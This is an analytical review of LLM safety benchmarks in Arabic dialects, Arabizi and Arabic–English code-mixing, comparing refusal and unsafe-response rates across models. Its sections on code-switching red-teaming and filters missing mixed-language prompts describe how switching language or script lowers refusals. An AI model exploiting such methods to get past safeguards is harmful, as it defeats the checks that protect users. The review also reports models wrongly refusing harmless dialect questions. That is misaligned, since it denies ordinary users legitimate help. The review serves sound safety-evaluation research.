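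The "Multilingual Safety" row of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports an automated test of the company's safety policies "across multiple languages", without a list of the languages. It gives only the change from Gemini 3.0 Pro, a fraction of a percentage point, and no rate. Even if Arabic was among the languages, a small change in an average over many languages would be little evidence about Arabic, and less about Arabizi.

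OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names no language or script when describing its refusal and jailbreak tests. One benchmark uses conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. Some of these might be in Arabizi, because people type it to ChatGPT, but the card reports results by category of harm, not by language. Another test uses prompts that automated attackers wrote to get past earlier GPT models, covering biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Half of these prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data, to check that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on. An automated attacker can change script, so it might have tried Arabizi too, but an overall rate of resistance would not show whether it did or how the model responded.

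Independent researchers have not filled the gap. The dialect test by Zaghouani and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only in Arabic script. Since these cards were published, Anthropic's *Announcements* page has listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) has reported that OpenAI released two new models on 17 November. The new models' cards may cover more languages or scripts.

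Anthropic's result for Arabic is reassuring about the form of Arabic that most software uses, but the Beirut test shows why it can't replace a test in Arabizi. ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in MSA, between 93% and 95%. In Arabizi they refused 70%, 44% and 84% of the same requests, and a developer could not have predicted from the MSA rates which model's rate would drop furthest.

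## Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan dialects compared with standard Arabic

Dialect differs from standard Arabic in words and grammar but is normally written in the same script. In all five models in the Beirut test, Egyptian and Levantine lowered refusals of harmful prompts less than Arabizi did. But the test was small, covered only two dialects, and counted refusals rather than harmful answers.

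SalamahBench, which Abdelnasser and colleagues revised in September 2026, is much larger and counts unsafe responses. It has 8,270 harmful prompts, each in MSA and in Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Of the three Arabic-centred models tested in all six varieties, two gave more unsafe responses in dialect than in MSA, by about 1.5 and 4 percentage points on average. The third gave about as many in dialect as in MSA, or slightly fewer.

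### Why each prompt appears in every dialect

The mix of subjects differs between dialects in ArabicDialectSafety, a collection of 24,051 prompts by Zaghouani and colleagues. Requests for adult content make up 51% of its harmful Egyptian prompts, and its Moroccan part has none. Regional teams wrote the prompts in their own words, which makes the language natural but the dialects hard to compare. If a model answers more of the harmful Egyptian prompts than the Moroccan ones, the reason may be the dialect or the difference in subjects.

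SalamahBench avoids this problem by translating each prompt into every variety. If a model refuses a request in MSA and answers it in Lebanese, the subject can't be the reason. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect, because researchers can look only at the prompts whose result changes between varieties.

The prompts come from nine existing collections, including AdvBench and the harmful part of AraSafe, plus 100 new ones on defamation, which the older sets barely covered. Gemini 3.5 Flash converted all the prompts to MSA, two other models screened the results, and people then reviewed 10,754 candidates for harm. The final 8,270 prompts fall into eleven named categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and hate speech, and a large "Others" category. The researchers left out harmful professional advice because a disclaimer can make such an answer acceptable, and automatic judges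 can't reliably tell when it does.

Gemini then translated each MSA prompt into the five dialects and revised its drafts. It refused 157 of the translations on the first pass, and dropping those prompts would have removed some of the most harmful ones. Repeated attempts and a second model produced all but two of the missing translations.

Native speakers have so far checked only a sample of the Egyptian translations. The Saudi version is the only Gulf Arabic in the set, and the paper treats it as one variety, although people in Riyadh, Jeddah and Dammam speak quite differently.

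### How the researchers calculate a shift

For each model, the researchers first work out the unsafe-response rate in each of the eleven named categories. Write R(c, d) for the rate in category c and variety d. They then calculate three quantities:

- Category-averaged rate: M(d) = [R(1, d) + R(2, d) + … + R(11, d)] ÷ 11
- Dialect Shift: DS(d) = M(d) − M(MSA)
- Category-Specific Dialect Deviation: CSDD(c, d) = [R(c, d) − R(c, MSA)] − DS(d)

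Dialect Shift is the change in a model's average rate when the prompts move from Modern Standard Arabic to a dialect. CSDD is how much more or less a single category changed than the average category. Both are in percentage points.

For example, Karnak, a model from Egypt's Applied Innovation Center, had a category-averaged rate of 21.5% in MSA and 26.6% in Lebanese, so its Dialect Shift in Lebanese is 26.6 − 21.5 = +5.1 points. In the category for indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), its rate rose from 42.9% to 59.3%, a difference of 16.5 points before rounding, so the CSDD is 16.5 − 5.1 = +11.4. For intellectual property, meaning requests for copyrighted or confidential material, the rate rose by only 0.6 points, from 62.7% to 63.3%, so the CSDD is 0.6 − 5.1 = −4.5.

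A category with a negative CSDD can still be unsafe, and may not even have improved. In every variety, Karnak's answers were unsafe more often on intellectual property than in any other category. That rate didn't rise much in Lebanese, and at 63% it had less room to rise.

Averaging over categories gives each kind of harm the same weight, however many prompts it has. There are 116 prompts on defamation and 1,046 on hate speech, so one defamation prompt affects the average as much as about nine hate-speech prompts. The average excludes the 3,503 prompts in "Others", which make up 42% of the benchmark.

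The judge was Qwen3Guard, the safeguard model that agreed most closely with human labels in the researchers' own check. Abdelnasser and colleagues count its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, although it covers responses whose harm depends on context. Across all prompts and varieties, controversial responses made up between 54% and 65% of the "unsafe" total for each of the three Arabic-centred models. The paper doesn't report Dialect Shift without them, so it is unclear how much of each shift comes from clearly harmful answers and how much from borderline ones.

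### Results by model and dialect

The three Arabic-centred models are ALLaM 2 (7 billion parameters), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion). ALLaM 2 and Fanar 2 are newer versions than the ones in the Beirut test. The table gives the models' unsafe-response rates as percentages, averaged across categories, then the mean shift over the five dialects in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

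| Model | MSA | Saudi | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese | Moroccan | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 | −0.8 (−1.7 to +0.1) |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.5 | +1.5 (+0.4 to +2.6) |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 25.9 | +3.9 (+2.7 to +5.1) |

Karnak was worse in all five dialects, and all its intervals exclude zero. Fanar was also worse in all five, but only its Saudi and Lebanese shifts are statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. ALLaM's rate fell in four dialects and rose in Moroccan. Its drops in Saudi and Egyptian are significant, but its mean shift is not distinguishable from zero.

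No dialect was consistently the worst. Lebanese had the largest shift in Fanar and Karnak, and Moroccan had the highest rate in ALLaM. Distance from MSA does not seem to be the main cause, since linguists usually place Moroccan furthest from MSA of these five, yet it had the smallest shift in Fanar. Models also do not seem to be protected in the dialect of their own country, since Karnak, an Egyptian model, did worse in Egyptian than in MSA.

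The model mattered more than the dialect. In MSA, Karnak's rate is 14 points above ALLaM's, while the largest dialect shift in the table is about 5 points. Even in its worst dialect, ALLaM was safer than Fanar in MSA.

#### Prompts that changed in each direction

The small net shifts are the difference between larger changes in both directions. The paper's appendix lists how many prompts in each category went from a safe response in MSA to an unsafe one in dialect, and how many went the other way. For Karnak in Lebanese, these counts add up to 483 prompts that became unsafe and 288 that became safe, out of 4,767 in the named categories. About one in six therefore changed, for a net increase of 195 unsafe responses.

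Dialect probably doesn't explain all of these changes. Models can respond differently when a request is reworded, and the judge makes mistakes in both directions. SalamahBench has no second MSA wording of each prompt, which would have shown how many results change for those reasons alone. But random changes should mostly cancel out, so they are a poor explanation for a net increase as large as Karnak's.

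When the same counts are used to recalculate the shifts with every prompt weighted equally, the mean shift over the five dialects is about −1.3 points for ALLaM, +0.9 for Fanar and +3.0 for Karnak. The directions are the same, but Fanar's and Karnak's increases are smaller and ALLaM's decrease is larger. In Egyptian, 202 of ALLaM's unsafe responses became safe and 121 safe ones became unsafe, a split that would very rarely occur by chance. The claim that ALLaM showed no real change therefore depends on giving each category equal weight. With prompts weighted equally, it was a little safer in every dialect except Moroccan, where there was almost no difference.

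Even so, ALLaM handled those 121 prompts safely in MSA but, by the judge's labels, unsafely in Egyptian. A developer who saw only the drop in the overall rate would miss them.

#### Qwen 3.8

The researchers also tested the multilingual Qwen 3.8 27B to see whether dialect effects occur outside Arabic-centred models. It was the safest of the four in MSA, with unsafe responses to 1.4% of the whole benchmark (roughly 115 responses). In dialect, the rate ranged from 2.5% for Saudi and Egyptian (roughly 205 responses each) to 3.6% for Moroccan (roughly 300).

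These percentages include the "Others" prompts, so they aren't comparable with the table above. On the category-averaged measure, Qwen's rate rose from 1.3% in MSA to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects, a Dialect Shift of +2.0 to +4.6 points. That is similar to Karnak's shift in points but far larger relative to each model's MSA rate, since Qwen's rate at least doubled in every dialect and Karnak's rose by at most a quarter.

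A model with a low rate in MSA can therefore still have a large shift. The safest model in MSA had one of the largest shifts, while the second safest had none or a small improvement. The size of Qwen's increase also depends on the judge. Results from a second safeguard model, Llama Guard 4, went in the same direction, while those from a third, PolyGuard, showed little consistent change.

### The kinds of harm that moved most

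The intellectual property and indiscriminate weapons categories account for much of the difference between the models. The table gives unsafe-response rates as percentages, with the range across the five dialects.

| Model | Intellectual property, MSA | Intellectual property, dialects | Weapons, MSA | Weapons, dialects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 22.9 | 28.3–40.4 | 19.5 | 7.4–14.3 |
| Fanar 2 | 30.1 | 30.7–42.2 | 13.0 | 10.4–14.7 |
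| Karnak 1 | 62.7 | 59.6–63.9 | 42.9 | 50.2–59.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.0 | 17.5–33.1 | not reported | not reported |

Qwen's change on intellectual property is the largest category effect in the study. Of the 166 prompts in this category, Qwen responded unsafely to 5 in MSA and to between 29 and 55 in the dialects. Because the category is one of eleven, this increase alone adds between 1.3 and 2.7 points to Qwen's Dialect Shift. Qwen's unsafe response rate for privacy stayed at or below 0.5% in every variety. Its rate for defamation rose from 1.7% in MSA to 12.1% in Moroccan.

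ALLaM's rate for intellectual property rose in all five dialects, although only the Saudi and Moroccan increases are significant. Its rate for weapons fell in all five. These changes largely cancel out in the average, so leaving out either category changes the result. Abdelnasser and colleagues calculate that ALLaM's mean shift would be about zero instead of −0.8 without weapons. Without intellectual property, it would be about −1.8 by the same method. ALLaM's only positive shift, +0.9 in Moroccan, becomes −0.8 without intellectual property.

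Karnak's result on weapons is more worrying than either, because its rate of unsafe responses was already high in MSA and the possible harm is severe. Karnak gave unsafe responses to 99 of the 231 weapons prompts in MSA and to 137 in Lebanese. The response changed from safe to unsafe for 58 prompts and from unsafe to safe for 20. The Syrian and Lebanese increases are significant after correction, and the other three increases are less certain.

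Karnak's increases were also spread more widely than the other models'. Its privacy rate rose from 7.7% in MSA to between 12.1% and 16.0% in the dialects. Its rate for nonviolent crimes, which include theft, fraud and hacking, rose from 23.2% to 34.0% in Moroccan. Its hate speech rate barely changed, so the CSDD for hate speech is negative in all five dialects, even though the rate in most of them is slightly above the MSA figure.

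Dialect Shift gives a rise in copyright violations the same weight as an equal rise in answers about weapons. A company worried mainly about physical harm would see ALLaM as safer in dialect than in MSA and Karnak as considerably more dangerous, while a publisher would draw different conclusions from the same results.

The smallest categories can't support detailed conclusions. ALLaM's unsafe rate for suicide and self-harm doubled in Syrian, from 3.6% to 7.3%, but the category has only 110 prompts, and the increase comes from four changing from safe to unsafe and none changing the other way. If dialect had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. A result needs at least six changes, all in one direction, to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Abdelnasser and colleagues mark the cells with fewer than six changes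 and rightly don't interpret them.

### Seven models on 500 prompts

The prompts in ArabicDialectSafety are closer to what people might type, because native speakers wrote them in their own varieties over six weeks. The varieties are MSA, Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan. Zaghouani and colleagues sent 500 of the prompts, spread over these varieties and the collection's seven kinds of harm, to seven models. GPT-5.2 labelled each response as safe or unsafe.

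| Model | Unsafe responses out of 500 | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fanar 2 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 0.2% |

The results suggest that these models seldom give harmful answers to plainly worded Arabic requests, including many in dialect. These results are the best available evidence on commercial models, since SalamahBench's dialect test covers only four open ones. The true rates of harmful answers are probably somewhat higher, because the judge missed some unsafe responses. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse than the safest models, but the others differed from one another by only a handful of responses.

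The test can't show a dialect effect, because the paper pools all six varieties into one rate per model. A breakdown by variety would not have helped much. If the researchers sampled in proportion to their full test set, about 240 of the 500 prompts were in MSA, about 50 in Moroccan and about 20 in Algerian. Fanar gave only five unsafe responses, too few to divide among six varieties. The varieties also differ in subject matter, as the adult-content prompts show, so even a large gap between Egyptian and Moroccan would have been hard to interpret.

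The collection also has no Gulf, Yemeni, Sudanese, Tunisian or Libyan Arabic. The published evidence on unsafe answers to Gulf Arabic prompts therefore comes from SalamahBench's Saudi ones.

The absolute rates in the two studies can't be compared, as Fanar 2's results show. The model gave unsafe responses to 1.0% of the prompts here and to 9.2% of those in SalamahBench, across all its varieties. Without the controversial responses, the SalamahBench figure drops to 4.2%, still about four times as high. Part of the remaining gap may come from the judges and part from the prompts, since many in SalamahBench were originally written to get past safety filters.

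### Wrong refusals in dialect

SalamahBench contains only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether a model that became safer in dialect got better at recognising harm or just refused more of everything. In the test by Zbib and colleagues, an earlier version of ALLaM refused about three times as many harmless prompts in Egyptian as in MSA, but hardly any more harmful ones. If ALLaM 2 is similarly cautious, some of its improvement in Egyptian may come from refusing too often. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have published how often ALLaM 2 refuses harmless prompts in dialect.

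A newer model has shown a more extreme version of the same problem in Iraqi Arabic, which neither collection covers. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on 340 questions and tasks, some in MSA and most in Iraqi Arabic or about Iraq. The questions included multiple-choice items on everyday vocabulary, such as the meaning of *hassa*, the Iraqi word for "now". In the newest model family tested, the version with the strictest safeguards consistently refused harmless questions of this kind as policy violations, but it answered everything in the MSA part.

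Alseelawi and Aljumaily call this the first documented case of a leading model refusing harmless text because of dialect. The finding is narrow. It comes from a set with 50 Iraqi comprehension questions and 20 in MSA, and the researchers have not yet published results for their own safety prompts, which are waiting for human judges. The MSA questions alone would not have revealed the problem. Some Iraqi words also look like unrelated MSA ones (*hwaya*, "many", resembles the MSA for "hobby"), so a safeguard that treats Iraqi as MSA could easily misclassify a sentence.

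### How large the dialect effect is

The Beirut and SalamahBench results are closer than they look, because one measures refusals and the other unsafe responses, and a model can fail to refuse without giving an unsafe answer. In Beirut, dialect lowered refusals of harmful prompts by up to 15 points, while the shifts in unsafe responses in SalamahBench are mostly under five. By the SalamahBench judge's labels, Karnak failed to refuse 20,784 prompts across the six varieties, and at most 9,823 of those responses, fewer than half, were unsafe or controversial. If other models behave similarly, a ten-point drop in refusals could mean an increase of five points or less in unsafe answers.

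The two studies also had similar results for the models they share, although they tested different versions. In the Beirut study, ALLaM's refusal rate for harmful prompts hardly changed in dialect, and in SalamahBench its unsafe-response rate stayed level or fell. Fanar's refusal rate for harmful prompts fell by about five percentage points in both dialects in the Beirut study, and its unsafe-response rate rose slightly in SalamahBench. Both studies used machine-translated dialect prompts, though two annotators in the Beirut study rated 27 of 30 prompts in each dialect as natural or mostly natural.

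For the models tested, writing harmful prompts in dialect instead of standard Arabic most likely leads to one to five more unsafe answers per hundred prompts. Fanar is at the low end of that range, and Karnak and Qwen 3.8 are nearer the top. ALLaM was no less safe in most dialects and may have been slightly safer. These are averages, and the change for a single kind of harm can be much larger. Qwen's rate of unsafe answers on intellectual property, for example, rose 30 points in one dialect. All four models are open, and the largest has 41 billion parameters, so the range may not hold for the much larger models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

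## Mixing Arabic with English in one message

Many people who type in dialect also use English words, but none of the Arabic tests described so far has a separate set of mixed prompts. Only one study appears to have measured unsafe answers to Arabic mixed with English. In two of the three small models it tested, unsafe answers were much more common than with plain English. But the study had no all-Arabic version of the prompts, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from mixing and how much from Arabic itself. The other evidence comes from mixtures of up to ten languages, or from English mixed with languages such as Spanish and Hindi. It suggests that mixing has little effect on the strongest models and a larger effect on some weaker ones.

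### How English enters an Arabic sentence

These are Levantine examples of the main patterns:

| What is in English | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One word, in Latin letters | عندي meeting بكرا الصبح | I have a meeting tomorrow morning |
| One word, in Arabic letters | عندي ميتينغ بكرا الصبح | I have a meeting tomorrow morning |
| One word, with the Arabic in Arabizi | 3indi meeting bukra essob7 | I have a meeting tomorrow morning |
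| A phrase | رح اتأخر because of the traffic | I'll be late because of the traffic |
| A whole clause | بعتلك الملف, let me know if it opens | I sent you the file, let me know if it opens |

English words written in Arabic letters have no fixed spelling. An Egyptian would probably write "meeting" with a ج at the end, which is pronounced as a hard g in Cairo, while a Lebanese writer would use غ. Software that identifies a language by its script would treat a sentence with either spelling as entirely Arabic.

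The same request can be written in dozens of mixed Arabic–English versions, depending on how much English the writer uses, where it goes and in which script, whereas translating the whole request into Arabic gives one prompt. The rate a study reports for "mixed" prompts therefore depends heavily on how the researchers built them.

A mixed prompt needs to be compared with both its English and its Arabic versions. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts in English and 75 in Arabic. If it refuses 85 of the mixed versions, the English words have probably made the Arabic easier for the model to handle. If it refuses only 50, the mixing itself has lowered the refusal rate. A study that compared the mixed prompts only with the English ones would report a drop in both cases.

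The rate of unsafe answers can be similar in English and Arabic when the whole request is in one language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) used HarmBench, a set of harmful English requests, and translations of it. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the plain requests in English and 5.5% in Arabic. A known jailbreak technique raised these rates to 61.0% and 65.0%, a far larger difference than the one between the languages.

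### The one test with Arabic and English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, mixed English into ten languages, including Arabic. The mixed Arabic text used Arabic grammar, with about 60% of the content in Arabic and 40% in English. This is closer to how people write than most of the alternatives, although 40% is a lot of English for an everyday message.

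The 814 generic prompts concern harms that most cultures recognise, such as violence and extremism. The local prompts, about 30 for each culture, concern sensitive subjects such as religious marginalisation in Arab countries. The researchers tested both sets on three small open models, with GPT-4o as the only judge. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for the Arabic part.

| Model | Generic, English | Generic, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
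|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 5.41 | 70.00 | 30.00 | 56.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.43 | 42.24 | 77.14 | 91.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.22 | 77.10 | 70.00 | 81.10 |

On the generic prompts, the rates for phi-4B and Mistral rose by more than 60 points, much larger increases than any dialect produced in SalamahBench. Llama's rate rose by about 10 points.

The comparison with English doesn't show how much of this comes from Arabic alone, since a small model might have done nearly as badly on the same prompts entirely in Arabic. The results for other languages suggest that Arabic alone isn't the whole explanation. With German, phi-4B's rate rose from 8% to 84%, more than with Arabic, and plain German seems unlikely to have had such an effect. But a rise that large in German could also mean that something in the way the researchers built or judged the mixed prompts inflated the rates.

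These numbers warrant some caution. Every English rate on the generic prompts, for all ten languages, matches a whole number of responses out of 74, which suggests 74 prompts per language (814 is eleven times 74). The three mixed Arabic rates do not, so they seem to come from a different number of responses. With only 74 English prompts, the 95% interval for Llama's English rate would run from about 23% to 44%, which includes its mixed rate of 42%. Llama's increase could therefore be due to chance, but the other two increases are far too large for that. The averages in the paper's text also differ from those in its table by up to about two points.

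The judge, GPT-4o, also applied a broad standard. It assessed whether an answer violated norms of "cultural respect, safety, or neutrality", which covers much more than usable instructions for a crime. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 32% of the generic plain-English prompts in this study, whereas Zaghouani and colleagues found that the same model gave unsafe answers to 2% of their Arabic prompts. The study's rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing its own conditions.

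The paper's description of its method doesn't specify a script for the Arabic, but its Hindi example is in Latin letters. If the Arabic was also in Latin letters, the prompts were partly a test of Arabizi. These figures are from the May 2025 preprint. Banerjee and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### Ten languages in one query

The best-known study of mixed-language attacks is *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024). It used 315 harmful English prompts that people had translated into nine other languages, including Arabic. GPT-4o then combined the ten versions of each prompt into a single query, which contains 7.83 languages on average. English makes up 21% of the tokens (the word pieces a model reads) and each other language makes up 7.5% to 10.4%, so roughly one token in ten is Arabic.

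The researchers tested ten models in May and June 2024, and GPT-4o also served as judge. The table gives the results, in percentages, for the six models in their main comparison.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, mixed | Refused, English | Refused, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43 | 29.52 | 98.84 | 52.73 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65 | 26.03 | 99.18 | 54.18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 | 3.18 | 98.96 | 67.03 |
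| Llama 3 8B | 16.28 | 33.63 | 96.51 | 45.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45 | 46.74 | 94.37 | 52.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.13 | 43.17 | 96.88 | 53.85 |

The paper's main result is that mixing Arabic with English led to 46.7% more successful attacks than English alone, but this doesn't match its table. The average unsafe-response rate over the six models was 14.2% in English and 30.4% in the mixture, a rise of 16 percentage points, or 114% in relative terms. The 46.7% figure equals Qwen's rate on the mixed queries, which may be a coincidence.

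Refusals fell by 32 to 51 percentage points, much more than unsafe answers rose. Many of the responses that were neither refusals nor unsafe were probably confused, as with the Arabizi prompts. The judge rated 89% of GPT-4o's responses to the English prompts as relevant, but only 67% of its responses to the mixed prompts. A response could also count as both a refusal and unsafe. GPT-4o refused 99% of the English prompts and gave unsafe answers to 14%, so nearly all of those unsafe answers must also have been counted as refusals.

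Claude 3 Sonnet resisted best by a wide margin. The larger Claude 3 Opus had almost the same rate on the mixed queries (3.21%), and the smaller Haiku had 9.04%. Sonnet was also the safer model in the 2024 Arabizi test. It may have had an advantage in this test because most of the harmful prompts originally came from a collection that Anthropic published, and the researchers suspect that Anthropic used them in training.

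The study has no separate result for Arabic, and its queries are unlike anything an Arabic speaker would send. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide for developers of mixed-language models, cites the study as evidence that mixed prompts can jailbreak models. These prompts can, but they are weak evidence about ordinary mixing, such as a person in Amman writing "meeting" in an Arabic sentence.

In a more relevant follow-up experiment, presented at ACL 2025, Yoo and colleagues mixed two, four, six and eight languages and tested the prompts on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Two-language mixtures drew more unsafe answers than prompts in one language, but fewer than mixtures of more languages. The total number of queries shows that the researchers built all 45 possible pairs of their ten languages for each of the 315 prompts. The data must therefore include 315 Arabic–English prompts, but the paper combines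 the results for all the pairs. Separating out the Arabic–English results would probably be the quickest way to get a direct answer about this mixture for those two models.

### Two languages without Arabic

Ordinary two-language mixing had a much smaller effect in a test with spoken prompts. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) translated 100 harmful prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and mixed the languages in pairs. In the pairs with English, the other language supplied the grammar and about half the words were in English. Native speakers checked the prompts before a speech program read them aloud to nine models.

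The average unsafe-response rate was 16.39% for prompts in one language and 17.01% for prompts mixed with English. The researchers say mixing is consistently riskier, but in their table the rate rose in only six of the nine models and fell in the other three. The largest rise was from 24.2% to 29.75%, in Gemma 4, a small open model from Google. The differences between models were far larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 2.6% of the mixed prompts, and Voxtral, an open model, to 47.8%.

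The design is similar to the Arabic test by Banerjee and colleagues, but their increases were up to a hundred times larger. Speech and the choice of models may each explain some of the difference. The baselines also differed, since the one-language average in the speech test includes the other four languages as well as English. That average is the better baseline for judging the effect of mixing itself, and it makes the increases of more than 60 points look like a poor guide to other models.

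Language pairs without English had a higher average rate in the speech test, at 20.92%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 6.8% for one language to 16.8% for these pairs. This could matter in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, where people often mix Arabic with French, but none of the tests described here includes Arabic and French on their own.

The newest written test, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, October 2026), covers more recent models. It translated parts of 190 harmful prompts into Chinese or Spanish, making nine versions of each, including the English original. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the prompts in every version, and the main judge labelled only 5 of its 2,691 responses unsafe. Mistral Small 4 refused between 73.7% and 88.4%, with English at the top of that range. The lowest rate amounts to 28 fewer refusals out of 190 than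 in English.

These prompts are less natural than the spoken ones. English always supplied the grammar, and a program translated pieces of each sentence separately and put them back. Most Arabic speakers who mix the languages put English pieces in an Arabic sentence instead. The researchers started with 300 prompts and dropped those that lost their meaning in any version or failed other checks, which left only three on chemical and biological weapons and none on copyright. In dialect, Qwen 3.8's largest increase was in intellectual property, so the test may have left out one of the subjects where the form of a request matters most.

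The English words in a mixed prompt can also help a model understand it. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, compared prompts written entirely in one of those languages with versions that mix in English. The mixed versions led to fewer off-topic responses. Unsafe answers rose in some combinations of model and language and stayed level or fell in others, depending on how the model's safety training led it to respond once it understood the request. For Arabic, the effect of English on understanding probably matters most for small models and for Arabizi.

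The closest parallel to Arabizi with English is Hindi with English, because many people type Hindi in Latin letters with no official spelling. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs post by a volunteer team, describes a test of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere, on harmful prompts that mixed Hindi or Romanian with English. The model refused 66% of the prompts and gave confused responses to about 30%, for example answering in the wrong language or treating the prompt as a translation exercise. If responses had only been counted as safe or unsafe, 96% would have been reported as safe. The post doesn't give separate results for the two language pairs, so it is unclear how much of the confusion came from the Latin-script Hindi.

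Mixing languages may also affect the filters that companies run alongside a chat model. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language prompts that people in the Global South had written for image generators. The researchers ran each prompt through ShieldGemma, a safeguard model from Google, once as written and once with the non-English parts translated into English. For 2.13% of all prompts, ShieldGemma flagged the English version as unsafe but passed the mixed one. Because that total includes harmless prompts, the share of unsafe prompts it missed must be higher. People may also mix languages differently when they ask for images than when they ask for advice.

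### What to expect in Arabic

Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini resisted mixed-language prompts best. They were tested on different mixtures, and only Claude's included Arabic, but all three also refused most harmful prompts in plain English. If a similar model reads Arabic well, adding a few English words to a message in Arabic script will probably change its refusals very little. This is a guess based on other languages, and it is weaker for Arabizi, which cut Claude 3 Sonnet's refusals by more than half in one version of the 2024 test by Al Ghanim and colleagues.

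Small open models are harder to predict. The available results range from almost no change in the speech test to a change of more than 60 points in the Arabic one. A useful test would give a model the same prompts in English, in Arabic and in a mixture of the two, with the Arabic in both scripts, and would include harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues included 50 harmless prompts, but nobody appears to have published a benign refusal rate for Arabic mixed with English, so it isn't known whether models refuse ordinary questions more often when they are asked this way.

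## How reliable the judges and test prompts are

In the 2024 test of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, people read every response. In the 2026 studies of Arabizi and dialect, an automatic judge labelled the responses and people checked only a sample. The checks suggest that judge errors are too small to explain the largest Arabizi effects, but they are large enough to change the order of models with similar scores and to leave some of the smaller dialect effects in doubt. Machines also wrote most of the Arabizi and dialect prompts, and native speakers have reviewed few of them.

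### Refusal labels in Arabizi

In the Beirut test, Zbib and colleagues checked Qwen3Guard's refusal labels against a human audit of 300 responses. They settled the annotators' disagreements to get one final label for each response.

| Responses to prompts in | Number | Qwen3Guard correct |
|---|---|---|
| AraSafe (mostly MSA) | 100 | 90.0% |
| MSA | 40 | 90.0% |
| Egyptian | 40 | 90.0% |
| Levantine | 40 | 95.0% |
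| Noisy Arabic | 40 | 87.5% |
| Arabizi | 40 | 77.5% |
| **All** | **300** | **88.7%** |

The paper doesn't report how many responses each group contained. The numbers in the table are inferred, but they reproduce all the published percentages exactly, so they are probably right.

Qwen3Guard was no worse on the two dialects than on MSA, so its weakness is specific to Arabizi. It misjudged 9 of the 40 Arabizi responses and 25 of the other 260. With only 40 responses, its true accuracy on Arabizi could be from about 62% to 88%. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual Cohere model tested as a second judge, judged 35 of the 40 correctly. Over all 300 responses, the two judges' accuracies were too close to tell which was better.

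People also found Arabizi harder. The two annotators agreed on 89% of all responses but only 75% of those in Arabizi. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people labelling at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For Arabizi, chance agreement was about 51%. The annotators' agreement was 24 points higher, out of a possible 49, so κ was 0.49, which researchers usually call "moderate". Over all the responses, κ was 0.78, usually called "substantial".

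When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, the final label has to match one of them. The average annotator therefore matched the final label on 87.5% of the Arabizi responses, the same as Aya and ten percentage points more than Qwen3Guard. This comparison favors the annotators, since their own labels determined the final ones. Still, even a judge that perfectly imitated one careful annotator would probably be wrong on about one Arabizi response in eight.

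#### What the errors do to B and H

Qwen3Guard made the models look better than they were. On the audited responses, its labels gave a benign refusal rate (B) of 16.7% and a harmful-prompt refusal rate (H) of 82.0%, compared with 23.3% and 76.7% from the human labels. The human figure for H counts nine responses that refused but also gave some of the harmful content. If those are not counted as refusals, H falls to about 71%.

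The largest Arabizi losses would remain even if every judge error in Arabizi were a missed refusal and every error in MSA were a false refusal. At the audited error rates, this would overstate each model's loss of H by 32.5 points. Fanar would still lose about 17 points, Qwen 7B 26 and Qwen 3B 31, but ALLaM's 25-point loss and Llama's 10-point loss could disappear. The true losses are probably closer to the published ones, because the judge counted too many refusals on harmful prompts in the audit as a whole.

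ALLaM and Llama each refused harmless prompts about 34 points more often in Arabizi, slightly more than this worst case. These increases may be underestimates, since the judge missed refusals of harmless prompts in the audit.

The drops in dialect are at most 15 points, which is less than the judge's worst-case error. But the judge was about equally accurate on dialect and MSA, so most of its errors should cancel out when the two are compared.

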